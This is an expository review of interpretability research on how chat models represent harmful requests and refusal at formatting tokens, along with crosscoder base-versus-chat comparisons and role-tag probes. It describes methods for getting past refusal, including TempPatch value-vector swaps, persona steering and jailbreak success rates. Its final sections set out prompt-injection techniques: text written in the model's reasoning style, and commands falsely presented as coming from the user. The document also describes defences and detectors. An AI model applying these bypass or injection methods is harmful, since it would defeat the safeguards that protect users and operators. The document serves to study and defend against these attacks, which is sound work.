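Leong and colleagues therefore intervened on the content that attention transfers. An attention head computes a value vector for each token, and the attention weights determine how much of it the current token receives. While the model processed a harmful request, they replaced the value vectors in only one region with those from the paired harmless request. They started with the heads that mattered most and gradually added more.

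A difference-of-means probe on the final layer measured how far the last token had moved towards compliance. The probe separated harmful from harmless requests with 98.7% accuracy. The researchers did not swap the last token's own value vector, because changing it would have affected the probe directly.

Swapping the value vectors of a few heads in the template region moved the score far towards compliance. Swapping those of the same heads in the request had little effect, and in most models a clear gap between the two regions remained as the number of heads grew. Information that a request is harmful therefore reaches the last token largely through the formatting tokens just before it. When only the request's value vectors change, the formatting tokens still carry information from the original harmful request.

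This is the best evidence for the content claim at formatting tokens other than the last one. However, every token in the template region can attend to the complete request, while a token in the middle of the request can attend only to the text up to that point. Any tokens placed after the request might therefore contain the same summary.

The swap also covers only the attention step, which brings information to the last token. The MLPs there can then transform that information before the model produces its first word, so separating the two steps would require swapping the MLP outputs as well.

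### From the first word to the whole reply

Leong and colleagues next tested TempPatch, a method that changes the value vectors at the template tokens throughout a reply, in a chosen share of the attention heads, and leaves the request as it is. They compared it with three known jailbreaks, which are prompting methods for getting a model to answer harmful requests. On Llama-3 8B, the jailbreaks succeeded on 0%, 29.6% and 56.6% of HarmBench requests, and TempPatch succeeded notably more often. The template tokens therefore influence full replies as well as the score on a probe.

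Probes at the template tokens of Llama-3 8B also distinguished jailbreaks that worked from those that failed. In successful attacks, the probes classified fewer activations as harmful at every template position. In failed ones, the share classified as harmful started low and rose sharply in the middle layers at the last few positions, from the role name onwards.

The direction that these probes use is also present outside formatting tokens. A probe trained on the last template token at layer 14 detected harmful text in the first 50 tokens of a reply with fairly high accuracy. A dictionary trained without formatting tokens might therefore already have a latent for this direction.

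Leong and colleagues used this transfer to defend against jailbreaks. A probe checks each token of the reply, and if it detects harm, the method adds the harmfulness direction to trigger a refusal. The defence reduced the success rate of the most effective jailbreak from 94.3% to 11.9% on Gemma-2 9B and from 56.6% to 16.2% on Llama-3 8B. These figures cover only harmful requests, so they don't measure how often the defence would block harmless replies.

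### Refusal without the post-instruction tokens

If formatting tokens are necessary for refusal, a model should not refuse when the prompt stops at the last word of the request. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) tested this in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* on AdvBench, a set of plainly harmful requests.

| Model | Refusal with the tokens | Refusal without them | Second rate as a share of the first |
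|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 Chat 7B | 100.0% | 85.3% | 85% |
| Llama 3 Instruct 8B | 96.0% | 58.9% | 61% |
| Qwen2 Instruct 7B | 98.0% | 81.3% | 83% |

The tokens make refusal more likely. However, without them, the models still refused most of the requests they had refused before, so these models can also refuse based on the request alone.

The drop in refusal has more than one explanation. In post-training, the model learned to write replies after these tokens. Without them, a prompt looks like an unfinished user message, so the model may continue the text as a document or as the user, who has no reason to refuse their own request. This fits one of Zhao and colleagues' examples, in which Llama 2 was asked for a tutorial on tricking people into doing things and began what reads like a magazine article about magicians. Refusal would fall in such cases even if formatting tokens had no special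 part in the decision to refuse.

The remaining refusals are also ambiguous, because a chat model can write line breaks or turn markers itself and so may supply some of the missing tokens before it refuses. To rule this out, a researcher would have to check what the model writes between the request and the first word of the refusal.

### Harmfulness at the request's last token, refusal at the prompt's last token

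Zhao and colleagues then compared activations at two positions. One was the last token of the user's request, before any post-instruction token, and the other was the last token of the prompt. At each, they averaged the activations of harmful requests that the model refused and of harmless requests that it accepted. They scored a new activation $h$ by which average it resembled more:

$$s(h) = \cos(h, \mu_{\text{refused harmful}}) - \cos(h, \mu_{\text{accepted harmless}})$$

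A positive score places a request with the refused harmful requests rather than the accepted harmless ones. These two groups cannot separate harmfulness from refusal, because all the harmful requests were refused and all the harmless ones were accepted. The test cases were therefore the model's mistakes, which were harmful requests that it accepted and harmless requests that it refused, such as a question about how to "strangle" options in trading.

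Both kinds of mistake, harmful requests the model accepted and harmless ones it refused, grouped by harmfulness at the request's last token and by the model's response at the prompt's last token. This held for all three models, although in Llama 2 the grouping by refusal appeared only in later layers. Zhao and colleagues also tried the positions around and between these two, but only the request's last token grouped both kinds of mistake by harmfulness in every model.

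Activations at the end of the prompt almost inevitably group by refusal, because the model predicts the reply's first word from that position and refusals begin with different words from acceptances. The same would be true of any token in that position, whether it was a turn marker, a line break or the word "please".

The result at the request's last token is more informative. Zhao and colleagues examined the activation there for harmful requests that the model accepts when the prompt ends at that token, and found that it groups with harmful requests. Later tokens cannot change an earlier activation, so the model starts its accepting reply from this same activation. Being last in the prompt is therefore not enough to make an activation group by refusal, at least if the reply starts at once. If the model writes a line break first, the decision to accept or refuse may form at the line break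 instead.

The difference between the two averages at the request's last token gives a harmfulness direction. Zhao and colleagues added it to harmless requests and compared its effect with that of a refusal direction from the prompt's last token. In Llama 3, the harmfulness direction raised the refusal rate to 94% at its best layer, and the refusal direction raised it to 100%. In Llama 2 and Qwen2, the harmfulness direction had a much weaker effect. The two directions have an average cosine similarity of about 0.1 in Llama 2, so they are nearly perpendicular.

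Harmfulness directions also vary more across types of harm than refusal directions do. In Qwen2, the harmfulness direction for hate, harassment and violence has an average similarity of 0.6 to those for other kinds of harm, compared with 0.89 for the refusal direction. This fits the idea that the model represents the request at the earlier token and prepares a fairly standard response at the later one.

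### The reply-inversion test

Since both directions can cause refusal, that result alone cannot show whether they do different things. Zhao and colleagues designed a task in which a correct answer uses a refusal word only for harmless requests. After the request, they ask the model whether the request could cause harm and tell it to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. For a question about how to kill the lights in a room, the right answer is "No".

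A vector that makes the request seem more harmful should change this answer from "No" to "Certainly", while one that only promotes refusal should not. In Qwen2, the harmfulness direction changed the answer for harmless requests, and the refusal direction mostly did not. Reversing the harmfulness direction made the model answer "No" about harmful requests, but reversing the refusal direction did not. Llama 3 gave similar results with a differently worded question.

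The comparison is weaker than it looks because the researchers added the harmfulness direction only to tokens before the question, but added the refusal direction to all input tokens, including the post-instruction tokens. When they added the refusal direction only to the earlier tokens, it had almost no effect in Qwen2. Part of the difference between the vectors' effects may therefore come from where they were added.

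Another of their experiments avoids this problem by always intervening on the same tokens, those before the question. They computed a harmful-minus-harmless direction at each token position and applied each direction to those tokens. In Qwen2 and Llama 3, the direction from the request's last token changed the most answers. This supports the view that the end of the request and the end of the prompt carry different information.

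The failed attempt with the refusal direction is also relevant to the content claim. The direction worked only when it reached the tokens after the request, as one would expect if refusal forms late. But those tokens include the words of the added question as well as the formatting tokens, so the result does not isolate the effect of formatting.

### Latent Guard, a detector at an ordinary token

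If a model represents a request as harmful at the request's last token even when it complies, a detector could read that signal there. Zhao and colleagues built such a detector, called Latent Guard. It computes the score $s(h)$ at the request's last token, averages it over all layers and flags the request if the result is above zero. It needs about 200 example requests to set the averages used in $s(h)$, and it runs while the model processes the prompt. The table compares its accuracy, in percent, with that of Llama Guard 3, a separate 8-billion-parameter model fine-tuned to detect unsafe content. The first three columns of results are for successful jailbreaks.

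| Chat model | Detector | Nonsense suffix | Persuasion | Jailbreak script | Harmless but refused | Harmful but accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | Llama Guard 3 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 76.0 | 84.4 | 45.5 |
| Llama 2 | Latent Guard | 100.0 | 41.6 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 93.9 |
| Llama 3 | Llama Guard 3 | 99.2 | 6.8 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 37.3 |
| Llama 3 | Latent Guard | 91.0 | 65.0 | 100.0 | 78.5 | 59.3 |
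| Qwen2 | Llama Guard 3 | 97.8 | 17.8 | 91.4 | 50.0 | 59.4 |
| Qwen2 | Latent Guard | 100.0 | 75.0 | 53.5 | 91.6 | 54.6 |

The persuasion results stand out most because Llama Guard 3 misses nearly all of these prompts. However, the harmfulness score is a limited signal here because persuasive wording sometimes lowers it. Suffixes and scripts more often lower only the refusal score.

Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned models on 50 to 400 examples of compliance with harmful requests. The models began to comply with new harmful requests, but the harmfulness score for those requests hardly changed.

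Latent Guard did much worse on text from other sources. In the eight unsafe categories of an OpenAI moderation dataset, the Qwen2 version detected between 20.0% and 50.9% of examples. Adding a small number of examples from the same category, such as 50, raised this to between 83.3% and 94.7%. On ToxicChat, a set of real user messages, it detected 34.0% of unsafe messages, against 47.2% for Llama Guard 3. The detector depends heavily on having examples similar to the requests it is tested on. Its strong results on harmful but accepted requests may be partly due to this, since those test requests came from Sorry-Bench, which was also one source of its examples.

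Latent Guard uses an activation from the request itself, not from a formatting token, although the request is inside a chat template. Safety-relevant information is therefore available at ordinary tokens, and in some cases it is more accurate than the model's own refusal.

### Controls for position and unfamiliar prompts

The simplest way to check what removal does is to replace the post-instruction tokens with the same number of ordinary tokens, then measure both refusal and the quality of answers to harmless requests. Zhao and colleagues did not run this control. If refusal returned to its normal rate, any tokens after the request would be enough to produce it. If refusal stayed low and harmless answers also got worse, the unfamiliar prompt would be a likely cause. If refusal stayed low but harmless answers stayed good, that would suggest refusal depends on the formatting tokens themselves.

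Even then, the prompt would be outside the model's usual format. A better control keeps the template intact and adds ordinary text before and after the formatting tokens, with all of that text following the full request. The user's message could end with a neutral sentence, and the reply could begin with one that suits both refusal and compliance, such as "Thank you for your message."

The experimenter would swap in activations from a harmless request at the same number of tokens in each stretch. If the effect on refusal rose steadily towards the end of the prompt, position alone could explain it. A peak at the formatting tokens would show that they have a role beyond their position. The experimenter would also compare refusal rates with and without the neutral opening, to check that it doesn't change refusal by itself.

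Leong and colleagues' swap excludes the last token, so the need to predict the next word cannot fully explain their result. However, they compare template tokens with tokens in the request, not with ordinary tokens placed after the complete request. Existing evidence shows that the tokens after a request pass on information that refusal uses, but not yet that chat formatting makes them better at this than other tokens in the same place.

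### Several refusal directions at several tokens

Later researchers have also questioned whether one direction is enough. In *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026) extended the method to 11 sets of requests, some harmful and others incomplete, beyond the model's abilities, or based on the assumption that the model has a body. They computed a separate direction for each set in Gemma-2 9B, Llama-3 8B and Qwen 7B. In Gemma, cosine similarities between the directions were typically 0.4 to 0.6, and some pairs were nearly perpendicular.

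That is well below the 0.89 that Zhao and colleagues found for refusal directions in Qwen2. One likely reason is that Joad and colleagues used a wider range of requests, since their safety directions resembled one another more than they resembled the other directions. Differences between the models may also contribute.

Adding any of the directions had nearly the same effect on how often the models refused. In Gemma, each raised refusal to at least 92% on prompts that call for refusal and at least 93% on benign ones. Rates this high leave little room for the directions to differ, but tests at lower strengths also showed broadly similar trade-offs. The manner of refusal varied with the direction. A direction from requests that treat the model as human led to replies about not being human, and one from incomplete requests led to short expressions of confusion.

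Removing directions gave a less uniform result. The table shows the percentage of previously refused requests that the models stopped refusing.

| Source of the removed direction | Qwen 7B | Llama-3 8B | Gemma-2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| General safety requests | 12.5 | 14.1 | 1.8 |
| Harmless requests that look harmful | 73.5 | 32.9 | 4.0 |
| Crimes | 48.3 | 39.1 | 14.1 |
| Incomplete requests | 1.3 | 17.6 | 0.0 |
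| Mixture of all 11 sets | 87.1 | 69.5 | 81.1 |

A direction from one kind of request seldom removes refusal in general, while a direction from a mixture usually does. This helps to reconcile the finding with that of Arditi and colleagues, whose harmful requests came from four datasets and covered a mixture of harms. The low figures for general safety requests need some caution, because Joad and colleagues also report in their text that removing this direction makes refusal of safety-related requests collapse, which is hard to reconcile with changes of 1.8 to 14.1%.

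They attribute the common effect to a core of dictionary latents that the different kinds of refusal share. They also cite Prakash and others (2026), who found refusal features that stay inactive until an experimenter suppresses earlier ones. With such backups, the effect of removing a single direction or a few tokens would understate their normal role in refusal.

The best token position for reading a direction also varied. Joad and colleagues chose positions by validation. In Qwen, they used the last token of the prompt. In Llama, they used the second-to-last token for adding a direction and the fifth-to-last, which marks the end of the user's turn, for removing one. Recording only the last token would miss the position that worked best for removal in Llama.

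### Refusal after a change of persona

A direction that indicates refusal midway through the network does not guarantee that the model will refuse. In *Refusal Lives Downstream of Persona in Chat Models*, Zhong and Li (2026) extracted a second direction from the last token of the prompt by contrasting system prompts that call for a compliant persona with ones that call for the opposite persona. They added this persona direction at layer 20 and tested 313 harmful requests. In some runs they also added the refusal direction, and in others they removed the persona direction again at a single layer.

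| Intervention | Refusal, Llama-3.1 8B | Refusal, Qwen2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 97.4% | 69.0% |
| Persona added at layer 20 | 1.6% | 31.9% |
| Persona added, refusal added at layer 14 | 2.6% | 23.0% |
| Persona added, refusal added at layer 22 | 42.8% | 69.6% |
| Persona added, then removed at layer 18 | 1.9% | 28.1% |
| Persona added, then removed at layer 20 | 96.8% | 67.1% |
| Persona added, then removed at layer 22 | 85.9% | 75.7% |
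| Persona added, then removed at layer 24 | 49.8% | 38.3% |
| Persona added, random direction removed at layer 22 | 1.6% | 32.3% |

The cosine similarity between the persona direction and the refusal direction is −0.18 in Llama and −0.28 in Qwen, so the persona direction is not just the refusal direction with the opposite sign. Zhong and Li conclude that the models still compute refusal in earlier layers and that the persona stops later layers from expressing it.

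Some of the layer pattern follows from the experiment's design. Removing the persona at layer 18 has nothing to undo, because the persona is only added at layer 20. Removal at layer 20 cancels the addition immediately, so the recovery to 96.8% is almost guaranteed. Layer 22 is the better test, because the model has already done further computation with the persona by then. Refusal still recovered to 85.9% in Llama, and removing a random direction at that layer had no effect.

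Refusal also fell by more than compliance rose. Of the Llama replies with the persona direction, 56.2% were degenerate, meaning incoherent or only partly harmful, and 42.2% bypassed refusal. When Zhong and Li also added the refusal direction at layer 14, 95.8% of replies counted as bypasses, but those replies leaked almost no harmful information. That run is weak evidence that an early refusal signal goes unexpressed, and they base their main claim on the removal tests.

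If their account is right, a probe at a post-instruction token in a middle layer could indicate refusal even though the model then complies. Their interventions changed every token position, so they do not show whether the override happens at the formatting tokens or in the reply itself.

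## Comparisons of a base model with its chat version

Researchers comparing a base model with its chat version look for anything that fine-tuning changed, rather than starting from a chosen behaviour as in the refusal experiments. If formatting tokens are mostly used in post-training, many of the changes should appear in the activations at these tokens.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) compared the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B in *Robustly identifying concepts introduced during chat fine-tuning using crosscoders*, which appeared at NeurIPS 2025 as *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*. They ran both models on the same web text and chat conversations, recorded each model's activations at layer 13 of 26, and trained a single dictionary on the paired activations.

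### One dictionary for two models

Lindsey and others (2024) introduced this kind of dictionary, called a crosscoder. It takes the two models' activations at the same token and computes one strength for each latent $j$:

$$f_j = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(e_j^{\text{base}} \cdot h^{\text{base}} + e_j^{\text{chat}} \cdot h^{\text{chat}} + b_j\big)$$

Here $h$ is an activation, $e_j$ is the direction that the latent looks for in each model, and ReLU sets negative values to zero. Each latent also has two decoder directions, one per model, which the crosscoder uses to rebuild the two activations separately:

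$$\hat{h}^{\text{base}} = \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{base}} + b^{\text{base}}, \qquad \hat{h}^{\text{chat}} = \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{chat}} + b^{\text{chat}}$$

If a latent helps to rebuild both activations, training gives both of its decoder directions a substantial length. If it helps only with the chat model, a base direction would just add error, so training shrinks that direction towards zero. The relative lengths therefore indicate which model uses the latent:

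$$\Delta_{\text{norm}}(j) = \frac{1}{2}\left(\frac{\lVert d_j^{\text{chat}} \rVert - \lVert d_j^{\text{base}} \rVert}{\max\big(\lVert d_j^{\text{chat}} \rVert, \lVert d_j^{\text{base}} \rVert\big)} + 1\right)$$

A latent's value is 0.5 when its chat and base directions have equal length, and 0.95 when the chat direction has length 1 and the base direction has length 0.1. Minder and colleagues call a latent chat-only if its value is at least 0.9, and shared if it is between 0.4 and 0.6.

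### Shared latents that look chat-only

The original crosscoder has an L1 penalty, which adds the following term to the reconstruction error during training:

$$\mu \sum_j f_j \big(\lVert d_j^{\text{base}} \rVert + \lVert d_j^{\text{chat}} \rVert\big)$$

The crosscoder's sparsity penalty keeps the number of active latents low, but it can also make a shared concept look chat-only. If a concept is strong in the chat model and weak in the base model, shrinking its base direction to zero may reduce the penalty by more than it increases the reconstruction error. The crosscoder then no longer reconstructs the concept in the base activation, even though the concept is still present there.

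The penalty can also be the same whether the crosscoder represents a concept with one shared latent or two separate ones. Suppose a concept has strength 10 and a direction of length 1 in both models. A shared latent adds 10 × (1 + 1) = 20 to the penalty. A chat-only latent and a base-only latent add 10 × 1 each, which is also 20. Training can therefore produce the two separate latents, and the researcher then finds a "chat-only" latent for a concept that both models represent.

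Minder and colleagues therefore also trained a BatchTopK crosscoder, which has no penalty on decoder lengths. It keeps only the strongest latents in each batch of tokens, an average of 100 per token. The shared latent in the example uses one of these places, while the separate pair uses two, so training favours the shared one.

To check the labels, they used a method called latent scaling. It takes a latent's chat direction and finds the multiple $\beta$ of it that best explains a set of target vectors $y_i$, one for each token $i$:

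$$\beta = \arg\min_{\beta} \sum_i \big\lVert \beta\, f_j(x_i)\, d_j^{\text{chat}} - y_i \big\rVert^2, \qquad \nu = \frac{\beta^{\text{base}}}{\beta^{\text{chat}}}$$

A ratio $\nu$ near 0 means that the direction explains something only in the chat model, and a ratio near 1 means that it is equally useful in both. Minder and colleagues compute the ratio on the reconstruction errors to detect a base direction that the penalty has shrunk away, and on the reconstructions to detect a concept that other base latents represent instead.

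The table gives the number of chat-only latents in each crosscoder and the percentage that latent scaling identifies as mislabelled (ratio above 0.6).

| Chat model compared with its base | L1, chat-only | L1, mislabelled | BatchTopK, chat-only | BatchTopK, mislabelled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 3,176 | 67.1% | 134 | 0.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 2,442 | 49.5% | 97 | 13.4% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 1,844 | 58.1% | 17 | 11.8% |

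Of the Gemma crosscoder's 73,728 latents, 62,373 are shared and just 134 are chat-only. Minder and colleagues also compared pairs in which both models had already been post-trained. They compared the Gemma chat model with a version fine-tuned on medical text, and a small reasoning model with a version given further reinforcement learning. Using the BatchTopK crosscoder, they found no latents unique to the later model in either pair. This fits the idea that the 134 latents come from learning to chat, although narrow fine-tuning probably also changes a model less.

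A chat-only latent may represent a concept that the chat model learned in fine-tuning or an old concept that it now uses in different contexts. The feature-drift account of fine-tuning would predict the second case, but the crosscoder can't distinguish between the two.

### Where the chat-only latents are active

In the BatchTopK crosscoder, 40% of the chat-only latents, or about 54, are active mainly on formatting tokens, which Minder and colleagues call template tokens. For 67%, or about 90, at least a third of activations are on these tokens. Formatting tokens are a small part of the crosscoder's training text, so both percentages would be much lower if the latents responded equally often to every kind of token.

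Two of the clearest latents are active mostly on ordinary text. One responds to requests for harmful instructions, with 27% of its activations on formatting tokens. Its activation reaches 75.8 on a question about building a bomb and is zero on a hostile remark about French people. The other responds when the user states something false, with 16% of its activations on formatting tokens. A second latent for false statements has 48% of its activations on those tokens, so the crosscoder has separate latents for similar content at different token positions.

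Other latents activate almost only on formatting tokens. One has 93% of its activations on these tokens and is stronger when the user wants a longer answer. For an apple cake recipe, its activation is 82.2 if the user asks for a detailed recipe, 19.9 for a "super short" one and zero for a single sentence. This is direct evidence for part of the content claim, because the prompts differ only in the request and have the same formatting tokens.

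A latent with 97% of its activations on formatting tokens becomes active after the model has refused. It also activates, though less strongly, when the experimenters write a refusal into the conversation as the answer to "Where is Paris?", so it seems to indicate that the previous reply was a refusal. Because it activates only after the refusal, it can't have caused the refusal, but a researcher who looked only at its label might mistake it for part of the decision to refuse.

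To test whether such directions affect behaviour, Minder and colleagues added them to the chat model's activations at the input tokens and asked the model how to make cheese. With the direction for harmful requests, the model first said that it could not provide instructions for making cheese at home. With a direction for stereotypes, added at five times the scale, it warned about harmful stereotypes. Both times it then gave information about cheese. The directions can therefore cause different kinds of refusal, but this test used only one question, and the intervention was not limited to formatting tokens.

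The crosscoder finds differences between the models, and these are likely at formatting tokens because the chat model learned the template in post-training. The share of chat-only latents at those tokens would probably be high even if the chat model used them only to track who is speaking.

### Combining the two models

To measure how much of the chat model's behaviour depends on the formatting tokens, Minder and colleagues built a hybrid of the two models. They took 512 user requests and the chat model's replies to them, and ran both models on each complete conversation. At layer 13, they put together a new set of activations:

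$$h_i^{\text{hybrid}} = \begin{cases} h_i^{\text{chat}} & \text{if token } i \text{ is a formatting token} \\ h_i^{\text{base}} & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

The remaining layers of the chat model then ran on these activations. The reply contains no formatting tokens until it ends, so almost all its positions hold base activations. The upper layers can use the chat activations only by attending back to the formatting tokens around the request.

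At each position, the experimenters compared the hybrid's probabilities for the next token with those of the real chat model, using the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence:

$$\mathrm{KL} = \sum_t p_{\text{hybrid}}(t)\,\ln\frac{p_{\text{hybrid}}(t)}{p_{\text{chat}}(t)}$$

The divergence is zero if the two distributions are identical. If only two next tokens are possible, and the chat model gives them 90% and 10% while the hybrid gives each 50%, the divergence is 0.51.

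They averaged the divergence over the full replies and separately over tokens 2 to 10. They started the second average at token 2 because the model predicts the first token from the last formatting token, where the hybrid has the real chat activation, so the divergence for the first token would be almost zero.

The hybrid's divergence was 0.239 over full replies and 0.507 over the early tokens. Interpreting these numbers requires the divergence when every position has its base activation, which can be estimated from the reported percentages. In the BatchTopK crosscoder, Minder and colleagues selected the 3,176 latents with the highest $\Delta_{\text{norm}}$, divided them into a top and a bottom half, and added the chat contributions of each half to the base activations at all positions. Over the early tokens, the top half lowered the divergence by 50%, to about the same level as the hybrid,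 so the divergence with base activations alone must have been about 1.0.

Over full replies, the starting value was less than a third of that, or below about 0.34. It was probably at least 0.267, the value after adding the bottom half of latents, since adding them probably didn't make the match worse.

| Change to the base activations | KL over full replies | KL over tokens 2 to 10 |
|---|---|---|
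| None | about 0.27 to 0.34 (estimate) | about 1.0 (estimate) |
| Bottom half of the selected latents added | 0.267 | 6% below no change |
| Top half of the selected latents added | 0.230 | 50% below no change |
| Chat activations at formatting tokens | 0.239 | 0.507 |
| All latents' chat contributions in place of their base contributions | 59% below no change | 78% below no change |

Using the chat model's activations at the formatting tokens removes about half of the difference between the models early in replies, but only about 10 to 30% of the difference over full replies. The effect is large for so few positions, since a conversation with one question in Gemma's template has eight formatting tokens before the reply, not counting the start token.

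The starting difference is itself concentrated in the early tokens, as Qi and others (2024) found for other base and chat models. One reason is that the hybrid predicts each token from the chat model's actual reply up to that point. Once a reply has opened with an apology or a numbered list, even a base model can predict much of what follows. Predicting the first few words depends more on whether the model has learned to answer as an assistant.

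The crosscoder also misses much of the difference between the models later in a reply. Combining the base model's reconstruction with the chat model's reconstruction error matched the full replies slightly better than combining it with the chat contributions of all the latents. Over the early tokens, however, the error did more than twice as badly as the latents. A list of chat-only latents is therefore a better guide to the start of a reply than to the rest of it.

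### Other explanations for the hybrid result

The chat activations at the formatting tokens also depend on the request. Layer 13 is counted from zero, so 14 layers of the chat model have already run, and in those layers the five formatting tokens after the request have attended to all of it. The hybrid therefore shows that useful information has reached these positions by the middle of the network, but not that it could only be stored there. Leong and colleagues' swap of value vectors has the same limitation.

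Part of the improvement may also come from removing unsuitable activations. The base model was trained on few turn markers, so its activations at those tokens may differ from anything the chat model's upper layers normally receive. If so, the starting divergence of about 1.0 includes disruption from these activations as well as the effect of missing chat-specific information. Replacing them would then lower the divergence even if the replacements contained nothing about the request.

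A control with the same number of ordinary positions would help to separate these explanations, but Minder and colleagues report none. Such a control could use chat activations at the last eight tokens of the request and base activations everywhere else. If the divergence fell as much as in the original hybrid, formatting tokens would have no special role. If it fell much less, the position control proposed for the refusal experiments, which places ordinary text after the full request, would still be needed.

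An experimenter could also test the reverse hybrid, with base activations only at the formatting tokens and chat activations everywhere else. A small divergence would mean that ordinary tokens can provide the information the upper layers need. A large one would mean either that the upper layers depend on the formatting tokens or that the base activations there disrupt them. To distinguish these cases, the experimenter could replace the base activations with the chat model's average activation at each formatting position, which resembles the upper layers' usual input but contains no information about the particular request.

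### Evidence from other data and larger models

Minder and colleagues repeated the interventions with the L1 crosscoder on 700,000 tokens from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real conversations with many chat models. The results were qualitatively similar, including those for the formatting tokens, so they do not depend on the 512 requests. However, both tests used the same small model and the same layer.

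The Llama crosscoders don't extend the finding about formatting tokens. Some of Llama's template tokens have very different embeddings, so the researchers replaced them with ordinary tokens, such as a double line break or a row of four hash signs. This keeps a visible boundary between turns but removes the reserved markers. The Llama runs also include no hybrid experiment. They do confirm that BatchTopK labels latents more reliably than L1 in a model with 8 billion parameters.

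Kissane and others (2024) trained an earlier crosscoder on the same two Gemma models, without Gemma's chat template. In it, 265 of the 16,384 latents (1.6%) were chat-only, compared with 4.3% in Minder and colleagues' L1 crosscoder. Minder and colleagues suggest that the missing template and the smaller dictionary both contributed to the difference. Training two crosscoders of the same size, one with the template and one without, would show how much of the difference is due to the template.

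Researchers have since trained crosscoders on larger models. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) compares Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B, and gpt-oss-20b with a DeepSeek reasoning model built on Qwen3-8B. Each crosscoder uses BatchTopK and is trained on 100 million activation pairs, half from web text and half from chat data. All four models have been post-trained, so a latent found in only one model of a pair reflects a difference between two post-trained models and cannot show what chat training added to either.

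## Probe experiments that change the role tag and keep the text

Researchers can test the effect of a role tag by changing only the tag and keeping the model and the text the same. Role tags are the formatting tokens that mark a stretch of text as system, user, assistant, reasoning or tool text. This test is more direct than comparing a base model with its chat version, which shows where chat training changed the activations but involves two models that differ in many ways at once.

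In ordinary conversations, role tags and writing style are correlated. Text in user tags tends to be questions and requests, while text in reasoning tags tends to be clipped notes about what the user wants. A probe trained on these conversations could tell the two roles apart by style alone, so high accuracy would not show that the tags affect the activations.

### The same text in five role tags

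Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, removed this confound. For each model, they took 250 passages of 1,024 tokens from two collections of pretraining text. They wrapped every passage in system, user, reasoning, assistant and tool tags in turn, which gave 1,250 sequences. At each layer, they trained a linear probe to identify the role $r$ from the activation $h$ of a single token:

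$$P(r \mid h) = \frac{\exp(w_r^\top h + b_r)}{\sum_{r'} \exp(w_{r'}^\top h + b_{r'})}$$

"Userness" is the probability that the probe assigns to the user role, and "CoTness", after "chain of thought", is the probability it assigns to the reasoning role. Assistantness, Toolness and Systemness are the equivalents for the other roles. The probes use activations at the words of the passage, not at the tags. The words are the same in all five versions, so any difference between their activations must come from what surrounds them.

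A probe could still detect the role from the text's position. Some templates put the reasoning inside the assistant's turn, so the final reply always starts later than other text. Ye and colleagues therefore filled the reasoning block with random text of varying length and put matching filler at the start of the other versions.

They accepted a probe only if it was highly accurate on new passages and also recognised the roles in real conversations, which were absent from its training data. All the probes in their later experiments met both conditions. Role tags therefore affect the model's representations of ordinary tokens in a way that a probe can detect.

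### When style and tag disagree

The next experiment used gpt-oss-20b and a conversation about growing tomatoes in which the user asks two questions. Ye and colleagues compared the correctly tagged conversation with a version without role tags and a version with user tags around the whole text. The table gives the average probability of each text's original role at the middle layer.

| Original role of the text | Correct tags | No tags | User tags around everything |
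|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 85% | 83% | 85% |
| User | 74% | 75% | 82% |
| Assistant | 96% | 92% | 92% |

Removing the tags hardly changes the result, even though the probes learned the roles from tags alone. When all the text is wrapped in user tags, the reasoning still has a Userness of only 2%.

A larger test covered 200 conversations and four models. The researchers kept the human-written messages and had each model write its own replies. They then put tool tags around each whole conversation, which imitates an agent reading a web page that contains instructions.

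| Model | Userness of user text, user tags | Userness of user text, tool tags | Toolness of user text, tool tags | Assistantness of replies, assistant tags | Assistantness of replies, tool tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 99.7% | 87.6% | 9.3% | 96.8% | 85.1% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 88.2% | 85.2% | 10.1% | 100.0% | 93.4% |
| Nemotron-3-Nano | 88.1% | 78.7% | 18.2% | 99.8% | 97.6% |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 83.6% | 75.7% | 19.5% | 92.7% | 90.4% |

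Userness stays above 75% in tool tags in every model, whereas it would fall to almost zero if the probes responded only to tags. The same pattern appears from the early layers onwards.

Ye and colleagues conclude that the models represent "tagged as a role" and "sounds like a role" as one feature, and that style outweighs the tag when the two conflict. The evidence for a single feature is weaker than the evidence that style affects the probes. The probes were trained on pretraining text, which contains little that resembles a model's reasoning, so training did little to make them ignore that style. If the direction for reasoning style partly overlaps with the direction for reasoning tags, a probe responds to both, and the model could still represent the true tag along another direction. A footnote in the paper similarly qualifies the claim, saying the features are the same "up to overlapping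 linear projections".

A researcher could check whether the true tag is still readable by putting user-style, reasoning-style and assistant-style text in all five tags, then training a second probe to identify the tag. High accuracy on new text would mean that the model retains information about the tag even when the first probe follows style.

The percentages also understate the effect of the tag in one model. In gpt-oss-20b, changing the tags from user to tool lowers the Userness of user text from 99.7% to 87.6%, which means the odds in favour of the user role fall from about 330:1 to about 7:1. In the other models, the odds fall by at most about half. These odds are approximate because they are calculated from averages.

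### From role readings to behaviour

In a prompt injection, an attacker puts instructions in text that should have little authority, such as a web page, and the model follows them. Ye and colleagues tested whether role probes can predict when this happens.

The researchers added text in the style of the model's own reasoning to 313 harmful requests. At the middle layer of gpt-oss-20b, this text had an average CoTness of 79%, compared with 68% for the model's real reasoning. When they rewrote the same arguments in ordinary prose, CoTness fell to 29%. Across six models, this rewriting lowered the attack's average success rate from 61% to 10%.

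They then sorted all 626 attempts on gpt-oss-20b, in both styles, into groups by CoTness. The attack succeeded in 9% of cases in the group with the lowest CoTness and 90% in the group with the highest. Smaller changes of style had intermediate effects. Changing only the sentence structure lowered CoTness from 79% to 42% and the success rate from 61% to 26%.

A second experiment kept the attacker's command unchanged and varied the text around it, for example by claiming that the command came from the user. The researchers measured Userness only at the tokens of the command. Across 1,000 attempts, the attack success rate rose from 2% in the group with the lowest Userness to 70% in the group with the highest.

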